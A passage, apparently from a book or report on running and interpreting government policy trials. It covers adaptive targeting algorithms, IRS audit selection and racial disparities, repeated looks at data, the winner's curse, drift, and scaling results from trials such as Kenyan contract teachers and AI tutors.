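The 5 per cent floor in Jordan was a compromise between helping the participants and learning what works. These goals conflict more when a trial is looking for a targeting rule than when it is looking for a single best version, because it has to learn how well every version works for every kind of person. A version that does badly on average may still be the best one for a minority, and if the algorithm drops it early, the trial won't collect enough data to show this.

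Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, measured the conflict. They showed each participant one of eight American charities and asked how people like them would feel, from −10 to 10, if the researchers gave it $1,000. The aim was to learn which charity to show to whom. Using pilot data, the team first simulated the trial under several algorithms. In one set of simulations, the results were:

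| Algorithm | Average score under the rule it learned | Average loss per participant during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.03 | 5.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.99 | 4.18 |
| Exploration sampling | 6.03 | 4.33 |
| The team's modified algorithm | 6.10 | 4.44 |

The loss is in-sample regret, measured against the best charity for each participant. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret but learned the worst rule. Exploration sampling, which beat an equal split in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations of choosing one version for everyone, had no advantage here. However, the differences between the learned rules were only under 2 per cent. When the team repeated the simulations with data from the main trial, the standard algorithms did about as well as an equal split.

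The modified algorithm draws 50 random samples from the results so far and learns a targeting rule from each. If 30 of the 50 rules assign a person to Greenpeace, that person has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing it. Each charity also keeps a minimum share, which falls slowly from 12.5 per cent to about 8 per cent over 1,500 people. The algorithm learns the final rule using only the four charities it favoured most. The modified algorithm cut the loss to participants by a fifth and still produced a slightly better rule than an equal split.

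In the main trial, 1,560 people took part while the algorithm was learning. The team then tested the finished rule on 1,505 new people, which the Jordan trial did not do. The rule scored 5.65, against 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice. All of the gain came from the 437 people whom the rule matched with the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. They rated the association 4.3 points above Greenpeace, although it scored only 0.96 across all participants. The rule also matched 125 people with Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and they would have rated Greenpeace 2.1 points higher. Because a rule can raise the average score and still give some groups a worse result, officials should check its results for each group on new people before adopting it.

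The trial measured people's stated feelings, which may not predict donations, and the team deliberately chose divisive charities. A pilot also included the Salvation Army, which both liberals and conservatives liked, and no targeting rule clearly beat showing it to everyone. The team left it out of the main trial to make the benefits of targeting visible. A ministry would keep such an option, because one version that suits everyone is simpler to run and defend.

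An ordinary trial with fixed shares can be enough to learn a rule if it includes enough people. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, used a one-week trial on 12.3 per cent of a large social media platform's users, a scale few ministries can match, to learn how much to pay different people for posting videos. When the method was tested on user groups whose data it had not used, its choices were about 2 per cent worse than the best ones, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for other methods.

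### Learning only from the people an agency inspects

A tax office records all payments, so it sees whether people paid, whether or not it sent them a reminder letter. But when it uses targeting rules to decide whom to audit, it learns whether a tax return was honest only if it audits that return. If it audits only the returns that look suspicious, it never discovers kinds of dishonesty it doesn't already suspect.

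The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, deals with this by running two kinds of audit. Most go to returns that look likely to be wrong, but for research it has also examined about 15,000 random returns a year. The random audits show how much tax Americans fail to report, but they burden honest people and recover less money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year:

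| How the agency chooses | Unreported tax found | Systematic error in the estimated average | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| A tenth at random, the rest by highest prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| At random within bands of risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

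Auditing the tax returns predicted to yield the most money found more than three times as much as random audits, but distorted estimates of how much tax Americans were hiding. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random removed more than half of the distortion and reduced the money found by 5 per cent.

The last method, the researchers' own, sorts returns into bands by predicted risk, picks the riskier bands more often, and then picks returns at random within each band. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the agency can use inverse probability weighting to get an unbiased estimate. Henderson and colleagues prefer this method because public agencies often have to produce unbiased figures. But the estimate is noisy, and in a single run it would typically be off by about 31 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent for auditing the returns with the highest predictions. Its errors go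 in both directions, though, so they tend to cancel out over many years, unlike a systematic error.

The researchers could run these simulations only because the IRS had kept auditing people at random. In 2022, IRS staff reported in *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias* (Roy, Collins and colleagues) that a lack of resources had reduced the number of these audits, and they were looking for ways to supplement them with ordinary ones.

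Ordinary audits make poor training data for an algorithm, even apart from how the agency chooses them. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* counts roughly 626,000 audits of individuals closed in the 2022 financial year, 85 per cent of them conducted by post. According to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), 40 per cent of people who get a postal audit notice never answer it, and the IRS then generally disallows whatever they claimed. A model trained on these records would learn to flag both people who claim too much and people who don't answer letters.

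### Unequal effects of a rule that ignores race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so its audit selection rules cannot use it. After a 2021 presidential order told federal agencies to examine how their programmes affect racial equity, Treasury economists gave a Stanford team access to anonymised tax records (Stanford HAI, 2023). In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated each taxpayer's race from their name and neighbourhood, and checked the estimates against other records in which some people had stated their race. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

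Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Differences in unreported tax do not explain this, since the gap remained among people who had under-reported by similar amounts.

The main cause was what the IRS chose to look for. Its programme for these claimants aimed to find overclaimed credits, which often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Black claimants made that mistake more often, probably in part because the rules stop people from claiming the child of a partner they are not married to. The people who owed the most unpaid tax were those who hid business income and so appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black.

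Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection rules on data from random audits to separate the causes of the racial gap in audit rates. The actual audit rate was 1.96 percentage points higher for Black claimants than for others. A rule that perfectly identified the largest overclaimed credits would still have produced a gap of 1.08 points, and a realistic model with the same target produced 1.75. A better prediction model could therefore close part of the gap, but not the part caused by targeting overclaimed credits. If claimants had been selected by total unreported tax, Black claimants would have been audited less often than others.

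Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. At the same number of audits, the new target would have raised the total cost almost tenfold, though the extra tax found would have more than covered the increase. With a fixed budget, the IRS would have had to audit fewer claimants.

### What equal treatment requires

Leaving a characteristic out of a targeting rule does not guarantee equal treatment, because other information can stand in for it. To check for unequal treatment, officials need to record the characteristic separately or estimate it, as the Stanford team did. They can then compare how often the rule picks members of each group, both overall and among people who are alike in the respect that is supposed to matter. Both comparisons showed unequal treatment under the audit rule.

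A rule can pass the second comparison and still be unfair if it is designed to improve the wrong outcome. In Jordan, cash did not help Jordanians find work, so a rule designed to raise employment would give them none. But two months later, Jordanians who had received cash scored higher on an index of well-being than the control group. If officials had aimed to raise well-being, they would have paid Jordanians too. Whoever chooses the outcome largely decides who gets the money, however accurate the algorithm is.

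Borrowing strength can also disadvantage minorities. If a small group has unusual needs, its estimates will be pulled towards everyone else's, and the algorithm will keep sending its members whatever suits the majority. The minimum share for each version limits the harm because it keeps producing data about the group. Officials can also enrol a disproportionately large number of people from small groups. But dividing people into finer groups makes them easier to identify. Bastani and colleagues point out that if only one woman in her thirties travels to Greece from a small island on a given day, anyone with the passenger list can work out her test result.

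When help is scarce, the people who would gain most from it are often not those who need it most. Suppose that coaching raises the chance of finding work from 40 to 50 per cent for people who have just lost a job, and from 5 to 8 per cent for people who have been out of work for years. A rule that maximises the number of jobs will give every place to the first group. If the ministry decides that a job for someone in the second group is worth four times as much, that group's gain of 3 points counts as 12, which is more than the first group's 10, and the places go to the second group instead. No trial can determine the right weight, so ministers have to choose it and publish it before the algorithm assigns anyone.

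## Reading the results correctly

In a live trial, officials can look at the results whenever they like, sort them by any characteristic on record, and act on them the same day. Each of these can make one version of a policy seem to work better than another when both work equally well.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the tax office compares two reminder letters that work equally well. Luck makes the gap between them widen and narrow as payments come in. If the office tests the gap once, at the end, it has the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If it tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, every look adds to that chance. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the totals for evenly spaced looks:

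| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

An official who checks a dashboard every working day for 20 weeks has 100 chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Readers should suspect this error when a trial had no planned end, or stopped before it, and the result is only just statistically significant. Early stopping also exaggerates real effects, because the trial tends to end when luck has widened the gap between groups.

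The simplest remedy is to fix the size of the trial in advance and test once. An office that wants to be able to stop early can plan a few looks at the data and apply a stricter standard at each. With five evenly spaced looks, a significance level of about 1.6 per cent at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. *Let Them Peek* (2026) reports that a schedule of planned looks shortened online experiments by 43 per cent on average.

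Some tests stay valid however often anyone looks. They work like a bet against the idea that the two letters are equally good:

1. Pair each person who gets the new letter with one who gets the old letter, and ignore the pairs in which both or neither pay. If the letters are equally good, the new one wins half of the remaining pairs, like a fair coin.
2. Start with an imaginary £1 and, for each remaining pair, stake 4.7 per cent of the current sum on the new letter. A win multiplies the sum by 1.047 and a loss by 0.953.
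3. If the sum ever reaches £20, conclude that the new letter is better.

When the letters are equally good, the bet is fair, so the sum averages £1 whenever the office stops. The chance that it reaches £20 is therefore at most one in twenty, since otherwise the average would be above £1. This limit holds however many times the office checks the results.

If the new letter gets 18.9 per cent of people to pay instead of 17.5, the sum reaches £20 after about 9,200 people per letter on average, though some trials take much longer. The fixed trial needs 11,800 per letter. The 4.7 per cent stake works best for a gain of exactly 1.4 points. If the true gain is less than half that, the sum tends to shrink, so practical tests spread the starting £1 over many stake sizes.

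*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) proposed always-valid tests for companies' dashboards, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built them into its testing service. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) reports simulations of a survey experiment in which nothing had any effect, with the results checked after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests falsely detected an effect in about 35 per cent of the simulations, and always-valid tests did so in under 5 per cent.

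Always-valid margins of error are wider than ordinary ones, but they can let researchers stop early. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between imaginary asylum seekers. With all the data in, 24 of 27 characteristics had a clear effect using ordinary margins, and 20 did using always-valid margins. However, with always-valid margins, researchers could have stopped early for some questions. The effect of one reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800.

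Always-valid tests are most useful when officials don't know how large the effect will be. In the simulations, when the true effect was 25 per cent larger than researchers had planned for, stopping early saved more than 20 per cent of the sample on average. An office that will run its trial to the end anyway does better with one ordinary test, but only if the share of participants assigned to each option stays fixed. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) reports one setting with adaptive assignment in which a single ordinary test had a false alarm rate of 10.8 per cent instead of 5.

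### Picking the best of many

Suppose the office tries 20 letters on about 1,440 people each, and every letter has the same true rate, 17.5 per cent. Each measured rate then has a standard error of one point. The best of the 20 will show about 19.4 per cent on average, 1.9 points above its true rate. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, but the office has picked the highest, which is high only by chance. If a minister announces a gain of 1.9 points, it won't show up in next year's payments.

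When a trial compares several versions of a policy, the winner's measured effect tends to be exaggerated, because the winning version is often one that also had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and published results are exaggerated in the same way when journals prefer successes. Readers should be wary if the only evidence for the winning version comes from the trial it won, particularly if nobody says how many versions lost.

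To correct the winner's result, the office can borrow strength across versions, as the Jordan trial did across groups. Statisticians call the method shrinkage:

corrected result = average + α × (measured result − average), where α = V/(V + s²)

Here the average covers all the versions, s is the standard error and V is the variance of the true rates, which measures how much the letters really differ. The office can estimate V because the variance of the measured rates is V + s² on average. In the example, the variance of the measured rates is about 1, which chance alone explains, so V and α are about zero and the winner's corrected rate is 17.5 per cent.

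If the variance of the measured rates is 2 instead, V is 1 and α is one half. The best letter's measured rate will then typically be 2.6 points above the average. The corrected lead is 1.3 points, which is the letter's true lead on average.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinkage on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage cut the average error of the first estimates, measured against the repeat results, by 12 per cent. A version that shrinks very large effects less cut it by 21 per cent, because simple shrinkage had pulled the estimates for real successes too low. The repeat results are also affected by chance, so the true improvement in accuracy was probably larger.

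An office that only has to choose a letter doesn't need the correction, because shrinkage doesn't change the letters' order when each goes to the same number of people. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared many corrections in simulations and found that picking the version with the best uncorrected result was the best way to choose. The correction matters when the office has to forecast the gain, for example to decide whether a new letter justifies its cost. No correction was best in every simulation. When versions differed a lot, the uncorrected figure was the most accurate on average, but reminder letters differ by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

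The most convincing remedy is a confirming trial, which compares the winner with the current letter on new people. The winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the new estimate is fair. Averaging it with the winner's first result would bring back part of the exaggeration.

### Searching through subgroups

If a letter makes no difference on average, officials may look for a group it helped. The Jordan trial sorted people into 16 groups. If a version has no effect on anyone, testing it separately in 16 groups at the 5 per cent level gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing three such versions means 48 tests, which produce 2.4 false alarms on average. Live records increase the risk because software can search thousands of combinations of age, region and claim history in minutes.

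A typical false discovery is an apparent effect in an oddly specific group that nobody mentioned before the trial, such as women over 50 in the north. The overall effect is close to zero, and researchers explain the group's response only after seeing the result.

Officials can guard against false alarms from comparing many groups by registering a plan. Before the first person enters the trial, they publish the outcome they will measure, the groups they will compare, the test they will use and the rule for stopping. Readers can then count the comparisons, and officials can use a stricter significance level to match. With 16 groups, a level of 0.3 per cent for each (5 divided by 16) keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent. Officials can still look at other groups, but they should treat any findings there as ideas for the next trial. Registration works only if somebody compares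 the final report with the plan.

If an algorithm is going to find the groups, a plan can't list them in advance, but it can specify which people's results to withhold from the algorithm. In sample splitting, the office searches half of the data for the most promising group or targeting rule, then tests that single choice on the other half. An ordinary test is valid because the second half played no part in the choice. However, each step uses only half the people.

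Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, used 14,116 people's real ratings of jokes to simulate a trial that learned which joke to show to whom. When they learned the rule and scored it on the same data instead of splitting it, 95 per cent margins of error contained the true gain only 2 to 10 per cent of the time. Increasing the sample to 20,000 did not help. They had made the test hard by including the most popular joke twice, so that many rules were equally good, but a ministry may well have several letters that work equally well.

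Their own method wastes less data than a single split. It learns a rule from everyone so far, scores the rule on the next batch of people, adds that batch to the data and learns again. Nobody's result helps to score a rule that it helped to create. Whitehouse and colleagues applied this to the Jordan trial, whose targeting rule Caria and colleagues had never tested on new people. The figures are gains in employment over helping nobody, in percentage points, with 95 per cent ranges:

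| Survey | Caria and colleagues' method | Scored on later participants |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Two months | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) |
| Four months | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |

All the new ranges include zero, so the trial doesn't show that targeting helped overall. The method could have missed a benefit, though, because it is cautious and gives some weight to early rules learned from few people.

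Among Syrian refugees, the estimated gain after two months was 7.1 points, with a range from 1.3 to 13.0. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as support for targeting help to refugees, but it is the only one of their nine estimates (three surveys, each for everyone, for Syrians and for Jordanians) whose range excludes zero. The estimate would not be significant after a correction for nine comparisons. The result is a good reason to run another trial with refugees that measures employment after two months.

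### When conditions change during the trial

Random assignment protects a comparison only among people who faced the same chances at the same time. Suppose two identical versions of a job scheme run for two weeks. In the second week employers are hiring, and officials have moved most people to version A because it is cheaper to run:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Week one | 50 of 500 succeed (10%) | 50 of 500 succeed (10%) |
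| Week two | 270 of 900 succeed (30%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) |
| Both weeks pooled | 320 of 1,400 succeed (22.9%) | 80 of 600 succeed (13.3%) |

A is no better, but more of its people were in the good week, which created the pooled gap of 9.5 points. That gap is nearly five standard errors, so an ordinary test would wrongly find overwhelming evidence for A. An adaptive algorithm that used the pooled figures would make things worse by sending almost everyone to A.

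A single pooled figure can mislead if the shares assigned to each version changed during the trial. Comparing the versions within each week and then averaging the weekly gaps corrects this. Here the gap is zero in both weeks. Inverse probability weighting also corrects it, giving (50/0.5 + 270/0.9)/2,000, or 20 per cent, for version A and (50/0.5 + 30/0.1)/2,000, also 20 per cent, for version B.

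Comparing versions within the same week removes changes that affect every version equally, but sometimes the gap between versions also changes. If a letter gained four points in January and nothing in June, its average gain over the half-year might be two points. That average is correct, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to send the letter in July. An always-valid test of the average doesn't solve this, because it can rule out chance without showing what effect the letter has now.

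*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) studies how to estimate the current effect while an algorithm is changing the share of people who get each version. Old results go out of date, so every version has to keep receiving some people, even if the same version is always the best.

In a stable trial, halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. If the results drift steadily, it takes about eight times as many over the whole trial, because each comparison needs four times the people and must draw them from a period half as long. Officials also have to assume a limit on how fast the results can change. An algorithm that rarely uses the losing version can't estimate that limit from its own data.

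Sahu and Wells use Yahoo's records of clicks on news to illustrate the problem. Among five articles, the most popular changed 11 times over 18 periods. Tax letters surely age more slowly than news, so an office can use older results, but it still needs to set a minimum share for each version.

Drift can come from a change in the people or in how they respond. Suppose a letter gains four points among the young and none among the old. If half the recipients are young, the average gain is two points, and if 80 per cent are young, it is 3.2. The office can correct for this by weighting the old results to match the new mix. As *TEA-Time* (2026) points out, weighting cannot help if the same people have started to respond differently. The office then needs new results, just as it does when officials rewrite a version midway.

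Methods advertised for drift may handle only one kind. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that assumes each version's average result, or its lead over a control group, stays constant, so it is not designed for a letter that stops working.

### Effects that wear off

A new version can also do well because it is new. Suppose a red envelope raises the payment rate by four percentage points the first time people get one, by one point the second time and not at all the third. A trial of one mailing will show a gain of four points. A falling effect could also mean that conditions have changed, so the office should look at people who receive their first red envelope later. If the envelope still raises their payment rate by four points, novelty is the likely explanation. If they are no more likely to pay than the control group, something else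 has changed.

The remedy is to run the trial through several mailings and use the later ones to forecast the gain. For a letter that most people receive only once, such as a reminder to new claimants, the first response is what matters, so no correction is needed.

Companies have the most evidence on how effects change over time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days, but the experts disagreed about how often this changes a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of every test. When Pinterest added notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent.

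Effects can also grow. Pandora, a music service, found that some effects of showing more adverts were more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

Complete reversals seem to be rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But the known reversals often took longer than two months. When Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month and less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

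Few platforms run many tests long enough to find reversals, so they may be more common than the experts think. At both Facebook and YouTube, low-quality content raised activity at first and reduced it later. The equivalent for a government is a version of a policy that hurries people, such as a meeting schedule that pushes jobseekers into the first available job. Officials who test such a version should keep the control group until they can see whether the jobs lasted.

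## Going from a trial result to a policy for everyone

If officials interpret a trial correctly, they learn how a policy affected the people who took part, with the staff who ran it, over the time it lasted. Extending the policy to the whole country changes the people, the staff and the duration, and the effect often shrinks. Sometimes the effect would have held, but officials never adopt the version that did better in the trial.

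### Why effects shrink between journals and governments

An official estimating the effect of a new letter will probably look up published trials, which exaggerate such effects. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of every trial run by two of the largest behavioural units in the United States, and compared 126 of them, covering 23 million people, with similar trials in academic journals. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials (a third more than in the control group) and 1.4 points in the units' trials (8 per cent more).

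About 70 per cent of the gap comes from selective publication. Researchers tend to write up trials with statistically significant results, and journals tend to print them. This distorts the results most when trials are small. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the typical version went to 484 people in journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials.

Suppose a letter truly adds 1.4 points to a response rate of 26 per cent, the average for the journals' control groups. With 484 people per version, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the result is significant only if the measured gain is at least 5.5 points. About one trial in 14 will measure a gain that large, and the measured gains in those trials will average 6.8 points, almost five times the true gain. If journals publish only these trials, readers will conclude that letters typically add seven points. With 10,006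 people per version and the units' response rate of 17 per cent, three trials in four would be significant, and their measured gains would average 1.6 points.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the interventions tested. Journal trials more often used face-to-face contact or changed the choices on offer, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Part of the larger effect is therefore real, but a government would have to pay for the visits to get it. The 1.4 points average every version the units tried, including the failures, so an office that adopts only its best version should do somewhat better. People who worked in such units predicted the size fairly well, with a median forecast of 1.95 points for the units' trials, while forecasters as a whole expected 4.

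### The same teachers under a charity and a government

A policy that depends on the people running it is harder to copy than one that only involves sending a letter. Kenya ran into this problem when it tried to hire more teachers.

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on short contracts, at much less than civil servants' pay. Earlier trials in Kenya and elsewhere had found that such teachers raised test scores at low cost, probably in part because teachers whose contracts are up for renewal have a reason to work hard. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, used the government's pilot to test whether the results depended on who ran the scheme. They randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group got no extra teacher, those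 in the second each got a contract teacher from the ministry, and those in the third each got one on the same terms from the Kenyan branch of the charity World Vision.

Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity but did not rise detectably under the ministry. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of this gap.

Bold and colleagues think politics explains part of the gap between the two groups of schools. In October 2010, four months into the trial, outside pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union pay for all of them. Teachers on government contracts could then hope for a permanent post however well they taught, which weakened their motive to earn a renewal. The researchers' surveys of teachers fit this account, and they found the effect only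 in the ministry's schools. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later, and pupils gained less where pay was late. The researchers call these explanations tentative. The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, because the trial assigned employers to schools at random.

The government also did not wait for the best design. In the trial, scores rose most, by 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers got the higher salary and parents' committees were trained to supervise them, although only 16 schools had both. The national scheme adopted neither this design nor the others that worked better. It hired teachers on non-renewable two-year contracts, which removed the incentive the policy was supposed to rely on.

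A government that wants to copy a charity's programme should repeat the trial with its own staff. It should also expect a small pilot not to reveal the opposition that a national programme provokes.

### AI tutors in three places

Three trials of AI tutors, which answer students' questions and give them hints in conversation, produced three different results in 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) studied Khanmigo, the tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, in 18 American schools. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave students at a large American public university a tutor built into their courses.

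| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | American university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over | Pupils behind in maths, aged about 11 to 14 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in two lessons a week led by a teacher, for eight weeks | One click away during daily remedial practice, for two school years | Optional help within a course |
| What the control group got | Ordinary maths lessons | The usual remedial sessions, some with other software | The course without the tutor |
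| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 in final grades |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 60th from the bottom. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm designed and ran the exams. The university result compares sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for that figure is weaker.

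Much of the difference may come from how much the students used the tutor and what they stopped doing to use it. In Sierra Leone, teachers put the tutor into the timetable, and 69 per cent of pupils used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, the median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Pupils there gained about as much as they would from Khan Academy without AI. At the university, activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have replaced study that helped students more.

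In a fourth trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and randomly assigned them to introduce the tools either at once or a term later. Exam results rose by 0.26 standard deviations for the average class. The researchers credit the instructors' knowledge of their students, but these instructors had agreed to join a study of AI teaching and had technical support throughout. After registering their plan, the researchers also decided to include only courses with supervised exams that ruled out AI. That was sensible, since students who use AI in an exam can get good marks without learning anything, but it is another difference from the trial that measured final grades.

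The four trials differ in age group, country, subject, software and measure of success, so nobody can tell from them which difference matters. Researchers can find out by changing one feature at a time in one place. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results when the tutor was part of a routine that had pupils get several answers right in a row, though the gain was only marginally significant.

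People can also emphasise different results from the same trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasises a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in Tennessee, which is the estimate for a pupil who stays in the programme for a full year. Many pupils leave as they improve, so a district estimating the gain from assigning pupils to the programme should use the lower estimate of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

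The AI tutor a ministry buys is also likely to differ from the one that was tested. Google replaced its model with a newer one two-thirds of the way through the Sierra Leonean trial. Khan Academy made its tutor open by default in January 2026 and has since redesigned it again. A single large trial goes out of date when products change this often, so AI tutoring is one area where governments have good reason to run small trials continually.

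### Temporary offers and permanent rules

Even with the same people and staff, a trial differs from a permanent policy because everyone knows it will end. Suppose a city offers a random group of residents free bus travel for three months. Some will take trips during the trial that they would otherwise have taken later, so the trial will overstate the effect of free buses. But hardly anyone will sell a car or take a job across town because of a three-month offer, so the trial will miss the largest changes that a permanent policy might cause.

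People generally overreact to a temporary offer when they can easily change the timing of what they do, as with purchases, holidays and dental appointments. They underreact when a change costs a lot and the benefits come slowly, as with training, moving house or starting a business. Both happen in a trial of a guaranteed income, which is why Watts and Munnell could expect opposite biases in the same American experiments. Enrolling more people doesn't remove these biases, because everyone in the trial faces the same end date.

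Daily records can reveal some of this. If bus trips surge in the last fortnight of the offer and then drop below the control group's level, residents were taking trips earlier than they otherwise would have, and officials can subtract the later drop from the gain. But the records cannot show whether some residents would have sold their cars under a permanent scheme.

A better method is to randomly assign how long the offer lasts. If one group gets a payment for one year and another gets the same payment for five, any difference between them in the first year comes from what they expect. The charity GiveDirectly has done this in Kenya, promising some villages monthly payments for 12 years and others the same payments for two. Abhijit Banerjee and other economists studied the trial after about two years, when both groups had received the same amount. They found that villages with the longer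 promise had gained more from new businesses, so a two-year trial alone would have understated the effect of a lasting payment.

### What a trial shows, and where

In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that governments expect more of randomised trials than they can deliver. The estimate from any single trial can be far from the true effect, particularly if the trial is small and a few people have extreme results. More importantly, the average effect depends on circumstances that the trial did not vary and may not have recorded, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. A government cannot tell from the result alone whether another place has these factors.

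Cartwright has often compared two nutrition programmes in South Asia. One, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, taught mothers how to feed their young children, gave the children extra food, and seemed to improve their nutrition. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi families men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the programme had taught the wrong people. Even ten more successes in places where mothers control the food would not have revealed such a problem.

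Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.37 standard deviations in classes where the teacher builds lessons around it and has no effect in other classes. The average effect would be 0.26 in a trial where 70 per cent of classes work that way, but 0.07 across a country where 20 per cent do. These are close to the Sierra Leonean and Tennessean figures, though nobody has shown that teaching style explains the difference. Deaton and Cartwright therefore want researchers to find out "why things work" by combining trials with theory and other kinds of data, instead of collecting lists of what works.

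Defenders of trials accept that results may not hold elsewhere, but point out that every method has this problem. A study without random assignment may also be wrong about the place where it was done, because of selection bias. That is a good reason to prefer a trial to a weaker study of the same people, but it does not settle the choice between a randomized trial from abroad and a less rigorous study at home. The economists Justin Sandefur, who worked on the Kenyan teacher trial, and Lant Pritchett compared estimates of the effects of smaller classes and private schools across countries. They found that a country would often do better with its own non-experimental data than with another country's trial.

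The defenders also reply that researchers can test whether a result transfers. The Indian charity Pratham groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. When state governments only trained their own teachers in the method, the teachers mostly carried on as before. Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues kept trying new arrangements until one worked in government schools, with a fixed hour for the method each day and supervisors who checked on it. The Kenyan trial did something similar by also assigning the employer at random.

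Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, then at the research network J-PAL, have turned this into a procedure. Officials write down the chain of steps through which a policy is supposed to work, then look for the best evidence on each step, from trials and from local facts. For an AI tutor, they would need to know whether local pupils are behind for lack of individual help, whether schools have working devices, whether teachers will make time for the lessons, and whether pupils who get such help learn more. Only the last question needs a randomised trial, and a foreign one might do. Officials can check the others locally without spending much. Bates and Glennerster thereby concede much of Deaton and Cartwright's case, since their procedure requires officials to reason about why the policy works.

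Live trials avoid part of this problem. When a tax office tests a letter on a random sample of its own taxpayers, using the system that will later send the letter to everyone, the trial already has the same people, place and staff as the full policy. The remaining risks are that conditions may change over time, that people may respond differently to a trial with an end date, and that some spillovers may appear only when everybody has the policy.

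### Cities that ignored their own results

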